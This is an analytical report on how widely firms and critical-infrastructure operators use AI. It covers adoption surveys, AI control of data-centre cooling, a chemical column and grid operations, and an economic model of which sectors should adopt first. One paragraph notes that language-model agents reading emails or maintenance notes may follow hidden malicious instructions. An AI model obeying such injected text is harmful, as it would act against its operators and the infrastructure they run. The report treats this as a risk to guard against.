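None of these figures measures what happens if the AI is wrong. Fiserv, which processes payments for banks and shops, uses AI to help detect fraud. In a count of firms, Fiserv and a florist who asked a chatbot for a slogan each count as one AI user. If Fiserv's system began to reject valid payments, customers in thousands of shops could have their cards refused, and most of those shops would never have appeared in any survey as AI users.

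Karpathy's main claim was about benefit, where the evidence is weaker still. Eighty per cent of McKinsey's respondents say AI has made them more productive, while 37 per cent say it has added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. These figures seem to support him, but people are judging their own productivity, and *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports from a survey of American executives that measured gains lag behind perceived ones. In a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in four countries, 89 per cent reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years, according to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない* (2026), a Japanese trade report. An individual's gain may also disappear inside a firm, for example when a clerk finishes a report an hour early but it then waits two days for a signature.

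### Large firms and the smallest ones

Large firms were adopting AI ahead of smaller ones long before chatbots. *AI Adoption in America* (McElheran, Li and colleagues, 2023) used a 2018 survey of 850,000 firms that covered older forms of AI, such as machine vision and automated guided vehicles. Fewer than 6 per cent of firms used any of them, but most very large firms did.

Large firms are still ahead. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the rate of AI use at 37 per cent for firms with at least 250 employees, about twice the national rate. But the smallest firms use AI more than their size would suggest. Allen finds that language model use is about the same in every size group except the largest.

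A very small firm is much like Karpathy's individual, since its owner has no in-house lawyer or analyst. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its small-business training programme in August 2026, and The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86 per cent used AI, though people who sign up for a business course are probably keener than most. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) adds that 86 per cent of the owners who used AI relied on ordinary chatbots, 73 per cent used free tools or spent less than $100 a month, and only 18 per cent used agents.

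Large firms have also moved further ahead in their use of agents. In McKinsey's survey, 40 per cent of respondents at organisations with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22 per cent. Agents need access to a company's records and software to be of much use, and large companies can more easily pay for that.

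### What 500 large companies tell their investors

Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, tried to measure how deeply 510 of the largest American companies used AI between 2016 and 2025, rather than whether they used it at all. They used the annual reports that these companies file with the securities regulator, because the law forbids materially false statements in them.

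First they searched each report for a list of AI terms and kept only the paragraphs that contained one. Then they had a language model, GPT-5-mini, score those paragraphs from 1 to 5, and checked the results by hand. A company scores 1 if it mentions no current use of its own and 2 if it is exploring AI or building the capacity to use it. It scores 3 if AI is part of particular products or processes, 4 if AI is in full production with stated financial expectations, and 5 if AI is at the core of its strategy and across its operations.

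In 2025, 11 per cent of the companies scored 5 and another 10 per cent scored 4, up from 5 per cent for the two groups combined in 2022. About two thirds of the companies that scored 5 were technology companies. The sectors that run critical infrastructure varied a lot, as the table of shares from Yu and colleagues shows.

| Sector, 2025 | No mention | Exploring | Pilot | In production or deeper |
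|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and services | 0% | 0% | 23% | 77% |
| Telecommunications | 0% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Health care equipment and services | 6% | 11% | 51% | 31% |
| Transportation | 15% | 15% | 46% | 23% |
| Energy, mainly oil and gas | 55% | 14% | 23% | 9% |
| Banks | 8% | 0% | 85% | 8% |
| Utilities | 48% | 13% | 35% | 3% |

Some of these sectors contain few companies, and the 3 per cent for utilities appears to be just one, the power company AES. Even so, nearly all the banks had at least piloted AI, while about half the utilities and energy companies mentioned no use of it. This agrees with the Census data, in which firms were least likely to use AI for production, distribution and sourcing. Firms that used it did so mostly for sales and marketing, strategy and IT.

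Annual reports are an imperfect source because they contain what a company chooses to tell investors. Caterpillar scores 1 in every year of the study, even though it sells driverless mining trucks. The water company American Water Works scored 3 in 2020 and 2021 and has scored 1 ever since, which may mean that it dropped a project or only that it cut a paragraph from its report. By sector, the scores have a correlation of 0.76 with the old Census question and 0.87 with purchases of AI products through the payments company Ramp in 2025, so they are more convincing for comparing sectors than for judging any one company.

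### Why size helps, and the dip before the gains

Much of the cost of using AI seriously is the same for firms of any size. Suppose connecting a model to a company's records, testing it and setting up checks costs $2 million. That is $100 per employee at a company with 20,000 employees and $40,000 at one with 50. Large firms also tend to have more data and can better afford a failed experiment. Yu and colleagues add that large technology companies often face more pressure from competitors to adopt.

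The study's figures support only part of this. Among technology companies, those with the deepest use of AI had about 36 per cent more employees than would otherwise be expected, but outside technology the link with size was weak and uneven. Since every company in the S&P 500 is large, the study can't show much about how large firms compare with small ones. The Census data are better evidence for that.

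A firm also has to change how it works, which usually costs money before it brings any in. Economists call the resulting path a J-curve, because performance dips before it rises. Suppose a billing office has 20 clerks who process 10,000 claims a month. When it adopts AI, two of them stop processing claims to clean up old records and train their colleagues, and output falls to 9,000. A year later the records are in order, all 20 clerks are back on claims and the office processes 12,000 a month. An accountant who looked at the third month would call the project a failure. Factory owners had a similar experience with electric motors, gaining much more from them after rearranging their machines.

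Yu and colleagues find this curve in profits, at least outside the technology sector. Non-technology companies had profit margins 2.7 percentage points lower at a score of 3 than at a score of 1, and 12.6 points higher at a score of 5. The comparison allows for lasting differences between companies and for changes that affected all of them in the same year. But the dip is no longer statistically significant when each company is compared only with others in its own sector, and the gain at a score of 5 is based on just 19 companies. They say they have not shown that AI caused either the dip or the gain, since profitable companies can afford more AI.

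They find a dip in productivity but no gain. Outside technology, revenue per employee was about 4 per cent lower at scores of 2 and 3 than at 1, and roughly the same at 4 and 5 as at 1. The gains may come later, or AI may be speeding up tasks that weren't holding the company back.

The dip favours firms that can withstand a bad year or two. It may also explain why a hospital or water company would wait, since a poor transition could delay treatment or cause staff to miss a leak, as well as lower profit.

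### AI developers as their own first customers

A developer's staff get its model first, know how it tends to fail and can change the software around it. Much of their work is programming, where a test often shows within minutes whether code works, and a bad change is usually easy to undo.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, the company says Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. No sector in the Census data has changed how it works nearly as fast.

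These are the company's own figures about a product it sells, and it used its own models to rate who led the work. The share of code a model writes also doesn't measure its share of the effort, because an engineer may spend a morning deciding what to build and an afternoon checking the model's code. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. But according to Help Net Security, people still had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

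Other companies are adopting coding agents too, but they lag behind. In McKinsey's survey, about two in ten respondents said their organisation was scaling coding agents, rising to 31 per cent at larger organisations.

If AI developers count as industry, then industry came first, because developers use their models before the public does and for far more demanding work. But they are unusual customers, since a power company can't rewrite the model when it makes a mistake or test a change to a substation by running it and seeing what breaks.

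### What early adopters can teach later ones

A vendor that fixes a fault for one early customer can fix it for all later customers. If a bank discovers that an agent misreads invoices with two currencies, the vendor can correct the fault before a hospital buys the same agent a year later. This depends on the bank reporting the fault. The bank has good reason to tell the vendor, but less reason to tell other banks, which are its competitors, or the public, who might move their money elsewhere.

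Early adopters also work out how to use the technology. The 6 per cent of McKinsey's respondents who credit AI with a significant share of profit are more likely than others to have decided when a person must check a model's output. Nearly three quarters of them have fundamentally redesigned some of their work, compared with a quarter of the rest. Later adopters could copy these practices, but many don't seem to have done so yet. In the Goldman Sachs survey, about 74 per cent of the small business owners who used AI had no formal policy on how their employees may use it.

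Early adopters' results may not carry over to firms that adopt AI later. Firms that expect to gain most from AI have the strongest reason to adopt it early, so their gains probably overstate what later adopters will get. Early adopters also tend to have better data and more technical staff, and firms without these can get worse results from the same software.

A good safety record is even harder to pass on. If an AI system has made 10,000 decisions without a serious failure, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its serious failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A utility that used it for 50,000 decisions a year might still have as many as 15 serious failures a year. This estimate also assumes that the utility's decisions are like the earlier ones, which is unlikely if the earlier ones were about invoices.

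Early use may also produce common standards, as firms write their habits into contracts and vendors offer the same terms to the next customer. A rule that suits an office can still be useless in a plant. Having a person approve each output works well for marketing emails, but a relay that protects a power line has to act in a fraction of a second, which is too fast for a person to approve.

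## How far has AI got into the control of physical infrastructure?

AI directly controls some physical equipment, but the best-documented systems have narrow tasks, such as cooling a data centre or adjusting two valves in a chemical plant. On power grids it mostly forecasts demand, detects faults and advises staff. Grid operators also use language models to sort requests and look up procedures, but not to operate switches.

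The answer also depends on what counts as AI. CISA and its partner agencies use a definition that includes even ladder logic, the fixed if-then routines that have run factory machines for decades. More recently, some operators have given control to systems that learned their behaviour from data.

AI can advise staff, act after approval or control equipment directly. It can also do offline analysis, which uses data copied out of the plant and has no effect until someone acts on the results.

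CISA and its partners give examples of AI uses at every level of a plant. Some newer controllers run small, pre-trained models that detect anomalies or balance loads, and supervisory systems use models to warn of early faults or predict when a machine will need maintenance. But the agencies list established and potential uses together, so their examples don't show how common these uses are. They also note that vendors now build AI into some devices, which means a plant can acquire AI by replacing a part.

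### Google's data-centre cooling

Servers in a data centre turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which pumps, fans and chillers have to remove. In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for this equipment, and managers decided whether to use them. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that the cooling systems used about 40 per cent less energy as a result.

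Google moved from AI recommendations to autonomous control of data centre cooling partly because the recommendations took operators too much effort and supervision to carry out. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, write that the operators had learned some useful habits from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but asked whether they could get the same savings without doing the work by hand.

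In the version that Google announced in 2018, the software sends readings from thousands of sensors to a system in the cloud every five minutes. Neural networks there predict how different combinations of actions would affect temperature and energy use. The system discards any action that it has low confidence in or that would break the operators' safety limits. It picks the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use and sends it back to the data centre, where a local control system checks it against its own limits before carrying it out.

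Suppose the system predicts that three settings would use 900, 950 and 1,000 kilowatts. It drops the first for low confidence, because that setting is unlike anything in the training data. It also drops the second, which would make one hall warmer than the operators allow. It sends the third, which would use the most power but stays within every limit.

The operators can leave AI control at any time, which returns the cooling to the ordinary on-site rules. If the AI breaks a safety limit, the equipment automatically and smoothly switches to a neutral state. The data centre therefore keeps a complete way of cooling itself without the AI.

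These limits had a price. Direct control improved energy efficiency by 12 per cent at launch and by about 30 per cent after nine months, still less than the 40 per cent reported for the advisory version. Gamble and Gao say that Google deliberately restricted the system to a narrower range of settings, giving up some savings for safety. (The two percentages may have different baselines, so the gap between them is only a rough guide to what the caution cost.)

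All these results come from Google. Data Centre Magazine (January 2026) still described the system in the present tense and said Google had deployed it across its worldwide fleet from 2016. Google's own post claimed direct control only from 2018, and only at "multiple" data centres. The magazine seems to have treated the advisory system and the later direct-control system as one, which makes it hard to tell how many sites the AI controls.

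### Two valves in a chemical plant

The Yokkaichi plant in Japan makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. It purifies the butadiene in a distillation column, a tower that separates liquids by their boiling points. The chemical company JSR ran the plant until 2022, when the business became ENEOS Materials.

Most of the process was already automatic. A standard industrial controller, called a PID controller, compares a reading with its target and adjusts a valve according to how large the gap is, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. This works well when one valve mainly affects one reading. On this column, the operators had to keep the liquid at a steady level while using as much waste heat as possible, and sudden rain could cool the equipment and disrupt both. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored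 by the control-system maker Yokogawa, reports that the operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

Yokogawa and the plant's owner tried reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a score for each result and learns which actions score well. Trial and error on a real tower full of flammable liquid would have been too dangerous, so the software learned on a simulator. Yokogawa (2022) reports that engineers then checked the trained model against past operating data, including how it would have responded to earlier problems. They also ran it on live data and asked veteran operators whether its instructions made sense.

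For the next six months, the operators reviewed the model's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. The companies let the model move the valves only after that. From 17 January to 21 February 2022, it ran for 35 days without anyone taking over, and everything the column produced met the required standard. At their old pace, the operators would have made about 3,360 rounds of adjustments in that time.

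Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Fixed rules limited the settings the AI could choose. It had no authority over the plant's alarms, emergency shutdown system, fire protection or interlocks (which block an action unless certain conditions hold), and these continued to work independently of it. Operators could switch the AI off and return to conventional control.

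The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown and continued for most of a year, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the system used 40 per cent less steam than manual control, but this counts only the steam used to keep the column's liquid level steady, so the saving for the whole plant would be much smaller. Sakura said in 2026 that the system had run for more than four years since the first trial without any problem caused by the model. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes it as an ordinary part of operations at Yokkaichi.

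Yokogawa sells this technology, which is a reason for some caution about the 40 per cent figure. ENEOS's decision to keep using it for years is better evidence that the technology works, since the company would lose money if the column made bad butadiene. The project began in August 2020, so the companies spent 17 months preparing to give an AI control of two valves.

### Power grids

A mistake on a grid can spread much further than a mistake on one column, because supply and demand must balance from moment to moment across the whole network. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025) reviews how American electric utilities use AI, including models that detect faults in streams of sensor data, forecast demand, and predict which transformers are likely to overload in a heat wave. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, presents machine learning in *Artificial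 Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) as support for operators who must make fast decisions.

Direct control is much less common. Researchers have studied reinforcement learning for tasks such as dispatching batteries and switching lines, but Stewart and colleagues write that the industry is still cautious about fully autonomous grid optimisation for safety reasons. In one proposed design, which resembles Google's cooling system, a neural network suggests an action and a separate calculation checks that the action obeys the laws of physics and the grid's limits.

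Their main example of AI-driven control in service is at Entergy Louisiana, which uses smart-meter data to predict when transformers will soon fail. The system has reportedly prevented 536 outages and avoided more than 48,000 minutes of interruption, or about 90 minutes per outage. The failure predictions are advice rather than control, since a crew has to replace the transformer. The system also reroutes power automatically, but utilities had automatic switches before they had machine learning, and the totals don't show how much the AI added. Nobody can observe a prevented outage, so the count depends on an estimate of which transformers would have failed.

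In California, utilities use sensors and AI models to look for dangerous conditions near power lines, and may switch off a line after a warning of high fire risk. The AI has an advisory role if a person decides whether to cut the power, and direct control if the software decides. Either way, a missed warning could lead to a wildfire, and a false one could leave a town without electricity.

Language models have made the most visible progress at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid and coordinates reliability for much of the western United States. Power plants and transmission companies must ask its permission to take equipment out of service for maintenance. CAISO receives more than 700 new requests a day and has about 3,000 outages active at any time. Allowing two important lines to be out on the same hot afternoon could leave the grid short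 of capacity.

In July 2025 CAISO was testing a set of AI agents for this work one at a time. It hoped to integrate them by December, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports that they were in production by the summer of 2026. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which built the system, and was reporting on an industry panel where CAISO presented its results.

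Each night, one agent reviews more than 500 of the next day's outage requests in under eight minutes and flags anything unusual. Another answers questions about operating procedures and cites the documents it used, and a third monitors critical outages and sends alerts. People then review the requests and make the decisions. CAISO's *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, written during the pilot, said that the AI would only advise operators, who would keep final authority.

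Khuhro reports that reviewing outages takes about 40 hours of staff time for each day of outages. The AI agents produce a nightly report in eight minutes, but staff still review the outages afterwards, so the difference between the two figures isn't a measure of time saved. The agents can still affect high-stakes decisions, for example if a report misses a conflict and a tired reviewer trusts it.

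Security rules also restrict where grid operators can run language models. *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a set of slides from the US national energy laboratory NLR, says that the rules for protecting the North American grid currently allow no cloud services, and proposes using models small enough to run on a laptop. Khuhro, however, says that researchers have demonstrated compliant cloud-based control-room software, and that OATI runs its own system in compliant private data centres.

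Stewart and colleagues write that many smaller utilities moved quickly to cloud services, and probably to AI, because regulators watch them less closely than large ones. Smaller utilities are also less able to test what they buy or make a vendor change it.

Product announcements can make AI's presence on the grid look larger than it is. In March 2025 the meter company Itron said it would add NVIDIA's AI hardware to a platform that supports more than 13 million devices. That figure counts the devices the existing platform supports, not those with the new hardware. Stewart and colleagues list fault detection and voltage control as potential uses.

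### Water companies and nuclear plants

Water companies use machine learning to find likely leaks from flow and pressure readings and to schedule pumps. Pumping is fairly safe to automate because a full reservoir gives staff hours to notice a mistake. If the software fills the reservoir at the wrong time of day, the company usually just pays more for electricity. Chemical dosing is much riskier to automate, since an error can make people ill before anyone has tested the water.

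The clearest example of a language model at work in nuclear power is a document search tool. The power company PG&E began installing it at its Diablo Canyon plant in California in late 2024 to help staff find information in a huge archive of technical and regulatory documents. The tool doesn't operate the reactors. Staff could still make a dangerous mistake by relying on the wrong version of a procedure, but they can open the document and check.

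The table compares the main cases.

| System | What the AI does | Authority | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres | Chooses settings for cooling equipment | Advice from 2016; direct control announced in 2018 | In service; number of sites unclear |
| Yokkaichi chemical plant | Adjusts two valves on one column | Direct control since 2022 | In service, according to its owner and vendor |
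| Entergy Louisiana | Predicts transformer failures and reroutes power | Advice and some automatic switching | Reported in service |
| CAISO outage review | Analyses maintenance requests and sends alerts | Advice | In production, according to the vendor |
| Itron grid devices | Could detect faults and control voltage | Varies by use | Announced in 2025 |
| Diablo Canyon | Searches plant documents | Document search, no control | Installation began in 2024 |

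### From advice to control

The number of decisions involved helps explain why Google and ENEOS both moved from AI advice to direct AI control. Google's system makes a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day, and an operator who spent one minute checking each would need almost five hours a day. At ENEOS's Yokkaichi plant, operators adjusted the valves about 96 times a day, so entering the AI's settings by hand helped them assess the model but saved them little work.

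Human approval makes more sense for rare decisions where a mistake would do serious damage. The half hour an engineer spends checking a plan to shut down a transmission line is a small loss compared with a blackout. So CAISO's agents may stay advisory for a long time even if they become very accurate, while software takes over more of the small, frequent adjustments that people don't want to make by hand.

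### Purpose-built controllers and language models

The systems at Google and Yokkaichi have little in common with a language model. Each takes in a known set of measurements and chooses among a known set of settings, so engineers can put hard limits on its output and compare its choices with years of records. A language model can take in and produce almost any text. CISA and its partners note that developers usually build some randomness into these models, so the same question can get different answers.

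*Assured autonomy* (2025) explains why this matters for physical systems. A language model produces a plausible continuation of its prompt, which works well for drafting and brainstorming. A physical process has to stay within its limits the whole time, so a plausible plan can still fail. For example, a plan for a water tank could start and end at the right level but let the tank overflow in the middle. A reader might accept it because the beginning and end look sensible.

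According to Khuhro, a team at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory found that language models have a lot of general knowledge about power systems but refer to types of data that don't exist, and sometimes write a query in the wrong computer language. CISA and its partners conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

Language models also have a security weakness that the controllers lack. An agent that reads emails or maintenance notes may follow malicious instructions hidden in the text. A controller that reads only temperatures and flow rates can't receive instructions that way, although an attacker could still mislead it with false sensor readings.

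So four good years at Yokkaichi are very weak evidence of whether a language-model agent could run a distillation column, and a chatbot's invented facts are no reason to distrust the controller there. Some new designs combine the two. In the Pacific Northwest team's design, an agent uses conventional grid-simulation software to check a proposed action before recommending it. The software can detect that the action would overload a line, but only if the agent sets up the right simulation and supplies current data.

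### Does safety itself slow adoption?

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor give two reasons why AI spreads slowly in high-stakes settings. First, the more complex a model is, the harder it is to anticipate during testing everything it will meet in use, so organisations and regulators hold it back. Second, developers learn more slowly because they have to keep each round of real-world experience small enough to be safe. They compare AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess in hours by playing against itself without risk to anyone, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades of gradual improvement.

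Their main evidence is a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a child is at risk of abuse. They found that most still rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old, and that none use transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. They acknowledge that more empirical work would help.

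This evidence is about judging people, so it applies only indirectly to pumps and power lines. A court might also prefer an old method for reasons other than safety, such as its low cost or a judge's need to explain the decision. The example of the hospital sepsis tool is partly counterevidence, since hospitals adopted it despite its faults. Safety concerns can slow adoption only if someone checks for the danger and has the power to delay deployment.

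The chemical plant fits their argument better. ENEOS and Yokogawa spent well over a year on simulation, review and supervised use before they let the AI control two valves. Google went from using AI for advice to giving it control in about two years, but it owned the whole site and kept its ordinary controls as a fallback. In both cases, safety concerns limited how much the AI could do more than they kept the company from using it. CISA and its partners mention other obstacles that have nothing to do with caution, such as old equipment that lacks standard data formats and processes that need a response faster than an AI system can give.

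Critics have mostly attacked the essay's larger claim that AI is a normal technology. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical work but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor use such points to play down AI's overall impact. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* argues that automating most human work would be highly abnormal, however long it took. Neither objection implies that AI will enter control rooms any faster.

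The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its five partner agencies seem to present a stronger challenge. They stated in May 2026 that AI agents "increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence sectors" and support mission-critical capabilities. The agencies may have information that they can't publish, but they give no counts, examples or source, so readers can't tell how many agents are in use or how much that number has grown.

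The agencies also don't say how much authority the agents have. Their guidance is mainly about language-model agents in IT environments, and they advise organisations to use them only for low-risk tasks. CAISO's outage agents would be enough to make the agencies' statement true, although they control no equipment. To contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, the agencies would need to show that agents are quickly taking over tasks where a mistake could cause serious harm.

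## In what order should sectors adopt a risky new technology?

There is a simple case for using a potentially dangerous new technology first where it can do the least damage, and only later in power grids and hospitals. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman model this argument mathematically. In their model, each sector has a best date to adopt, but firms left to themselves may adopt in the reverse order. The dates depend on guesses, and other economists dispute the model's account of how people discover harm.

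### How waiting helps

In the model, every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have harmful uses that nobody has found yet. If these come to light, an event Acemoglu and Lensman call a disaster, each sector goes back to the old technology if it can. Some can't, and they go on doing damage every year. For example, schools might be unable to withdraw chatbots even after it became clear that the chatbots harmed learning.

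Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it has the same chance of arriving in each year, so every year without one is slight evidence that the technology is safe. A sector that waits a year gives up that year's extra output but can't get stuck during it.

The table lists the symbols, with the values that Acemoglu and Lensman use in their main illustration.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
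|---|---|---|
| δ | Yearly damage from a stuck sector, as a multiple of the new technology's quality | 1 to 5, depending on the sector |
| α | How well the new technology suits the sector | 1 |
| η | Chance that a sector using it can't go back after a disaster | 0.5 |
| μ | Estimated chance that there will ever be a disaster, given none so far | 0.2 at first, then falling |
| λ | Yearly rate at which the disaster arrives, if there is going to be one | 0.05 |
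| q | Quality gap, the natural logarithm of the new technology's quality divided by the old one's | 0 at first, then rising by 0.006 a year |
| gO, gN | Yearly growth in the quality of the old and new technologies | 0.02 and 0.026 |
| ρ | Discount rate, at which future output counts for less | 0.04 |
| L | Damage level below which a sector should adopt | Calculated for each year |

A sector should adopt the new technology once its damage δ is below L, where

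L = α + (ρ − gN) × [(α − e^(−q)) / (μλη) − e^(−q) / (ρ − gO)]

The rule comes from comparing a year's gain from switching with a year's expected loss. The old technology's quality is a fraction e^(−q) of the new one's, so switching adds α − e^(−q) to output. The loss occurs only if the disaster arrives that year and the sector gets stuck, which has a probability of about μλη. A stuck sector permanently loses the old technology's output, worth e^(−q)/(ρ − gO) today, and has a net loss of δ − α every year, worth (δ − α)/(ρ − gN) today. L is the damage at which the gain equals the expected loss.

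### The rule in numbers

If nothing has gone wrong by year 20, the estimated chance of a disaster has fallen from 20 per cent to 8.4 per cent. The old technology produces 0.887 for every 1 that the new one produces, so the gain from switching is 0.113. The chance of getting stuck that year is 0.0021, or about 1 in 475.

A sector with damage of 1.1 that got stuck would lose 44.3 in output from the old technology and suffer 7.1 in net damage. Multiplying the total by 0.0021 gives an expected loss of 0.108, slightly less than the gain, so the sector should switch. For a sector with damage of 4, the net damage would be 214, which raises the expected loss to 0.545. That is nearly five times the gain, so the sector should wait.

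In year 40 the second sector's gain of 0.213 exceeds its expected loss of 0.207, so it can switch too. More exactly, the best dates for the two sectors to switch are 19.6 and 39.6 years after the start. L is 1.13 in year 20 and 4.10 in year 40.

Adoption should start slowly and then speed up. No sector should switch before year 18. About 3 per cent of sectors should have switched by year 20, 29 per cent by year 30 and 78 per cent by year 40, with the last switching in year 43.

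In the journal version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) keep the same rule and values, so these dates stand. However, adoption now accelerates when the new technology's growth advantage is below a certain limit, whereas in the 2023 working paper it accelerated only when the advantage was above that limit. Since the limit rises over time, adoption eventually accelerates in both of their examples. They also add sectors whose damage is smaller than the new technology's output. A sector that could do no damage should switch as soon as the new technology is better than the old one.

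### What else moves a sector forward or back

A sector's place in the order depends on more than damage. The next table shows the results of applying the same rule while changing one value at a time.

| Change from the main illustration | Damage 1.1 adopts | Damage 4 adopts |
|---|---|---|
| None | Year 20 | Year 40 |
| Initial chance of disaster 10% instead of 20% | Year 13 | Year 29 |
| Initial chance of disaster 50% | Year 34 | Year 60 |
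| New technology about 10% better at the start | Year 11 | Year 35 |
| New technology grows 3.8% a year instead of 2.6% | Year 15 | Year 54 |
| Chance of getting stuck 10% instead of 50% | Year 7 | Year 20 |

The last row matters most for critical infrastructure. A sector that could do a lot of damage but has only a 10% chance of getting stuck should adopt at the same time as a sector that could do little damage but has a 50% chance. Google's data centres and the Yokkaichi chemical plant both kept conventional controls that could take over from the AI, which is roughly what a low η means in practice. By this reasoning, both had a good case for adopting early.

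The order should also depend on how much each sector benefits. In the *Online Appendix* to the published paper, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) let α and η differ between sectors, which gives each sector its own threshold. If the new technology suits a sector 20 per cent better than in the main illustration (α = 1.2), a sector with damage of 4 should adopt around year 28 instead of year 40. So a hospital might reasonably adopt the technology before a less dangerous business that has little to gain.

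Faster progress widens the gap between the two sectors' adoption dates. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage grows with the technology's quality, because a more capable system does more harm when someone misuses it. A permanent net loss that starts at 1 a year and grows at 2.6 per cent is worth 71 today. If it grows at 3.8 per cent, it is worth 500. The dangerous sector therefore adopts 14 years later, while the safer one adopts five years earlier because the extra output arrives sooner. If damage instead stayed constant as the technology improved, faster growth would bring adoption forward.

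The dates shouldn't be read as forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman took the growth rates from a McKinsey report that expected AI and other automation to add between 0.6 and 3.6 percentage points to American growth. They got the 20 per cent by doubling AI experts' median estimate of existential risk in a survey, about 10 per cent, to cover lesser harms. They chose the range of damage, the chance of getting stuck and the 20-year average wait for a disaster without citing any data. The model also can't be used if the new technology grows faster than the discount rate, because future output is then worth an infinite amount. With these values, that excludes growth advantages of 2 points or more, which make up over half of McKinsey's range.

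### Why firms may go in the wrong order

A firm counts only the damage it expects to bear, which Acemoglu and Lensman call γ. It otherwise follows the same rule, so it adopts once γ is below L. Suppose firms bear only the square root of the damage they do. A firm that does damage of 4 then counts only 2, and adopts in year 29 instead of year 40. A firm that does damage of 1.1 adopts less than a year early. In this case, sectors still adopt in the right order, but the most dangerous ones adopt too early by the most years.

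Sectors adopt in the wrong order when the firms that could do the most harm bear the least of it. Imagine a warehouse company and a grid operator. A disaster at the warehouse company would do damage of 2, nearly all of it to the company's own stock and machines. A disaster at the grid operator would do damage of 4, but the operator would bear only 1.1, and households and other businesses would bear the rest. The warehouse company should adopt in year 29, and it does. The grid operator should adopt in year 40 but adopts in year 20, nine years before the warehouse company.

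A critical business could be first to adopt AI because other people would bear the harm from its mistakes. That would be a bad reason for industry to go first, and adoption figures alone wouldn't show whether the reason was good or bad.

So far utilities don't seem to have acted like this grid operator, since many large American ones mention no use of AI to their investors. Regulators and the threat of lawsuits may already make utilities bear much of the damage, or utilities may have less to gain. AI developers look more like the grid operator. They use their own models first and benefit a great deal, and much of the harm from a dangerous model could fall on people outside the company.

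### Taxes and temporary bans

Economists often recommend a tax when a firm's decision harms others. In this model, a separate tax for each sector would work perfectly. Each tax would equal the expected damage that the firm ignores. When α is 1, this is μλη(δ − γ)/(ρ − gN) as a share of the new technology's output. The warehouse would pay nothing, while the grid operator would pay about 44 per cent in year 20 and 17 per cent in year 40, as fear of a disaster fades.

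Setting such taxes takes detailed knowledge of every sector. A single tax for all sectors is easier to run, but it can't change the order in which they adopt the technology. It makes the technology less attractive to every firm by the same amount, so the firms that expect to bear the least damage still go first. Delaying the grid operator until year 40 would take a tax of about 17.5 per cent of the new technology's output. That tax would also delay the warehouse until year 46, although it should switch in year 29.

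If the ranking of sectors by private damage is the exact reverse of their ranking by social damage, a uniform tax can at best keep every sector out until some date and then let them all in together. The regulator can't use the tax to admit the safe sectors early, because the dangerous ones would adopt the technology first.

A regulator can change the order by temporarily banning adoption in sectors at or above a chosen damage level. Sectors below that level decide for themselves. If the level is 3 and the ban ends in year 40, the warehouse adopts in year 29 and the grid operator in year 40, which is almost exactly right.

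| | Warehouse | Grid operator |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to society | 2 | 4 |
| Damage the firm bears | 2 | 1.1 |
| Best year to adopt | 29 | 40 |
| Year the firm chooses | 29 | 20 |
| With the uniform tax | 46 | 40 |
| With the temporary ban | 29 | 40 |

Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some ban of this kind is always better than leaving firms alone if every firm bears less than the full damage. But the ban isn't tailored to each sector. Two barred sectors with damage of 3.5 and 5 might both start in year 40, over two years too late for the first and three years too early for the second. The ban also doesn't slow sectors whose damage is below the chosen level, so combining it with a tax works better than using either alone.

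(Acemoglu and Lensman call this policy a regulatory sandbox. Most regulators use that term for something different, a supervised trial with a limited number of customers.)

The regulator needs at least a rough idea of which uses are dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman compare this with the EU's AI Act, which puts stricter duties on high-risk uses such as operating critical infrastructure. The EU has since postponed those duties, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. The Act sorts AI by use, which suits the problem better than sorting by industry.

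### Learning by use

The model's estimate of danger falls at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. In the main illustration, it drops from 20 per cent to about 9 per cent during the first 18 years, before any sector has switched. Acemoglu and Lensman say they made the rate independent of adoption mainly for simplicity, and that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption.

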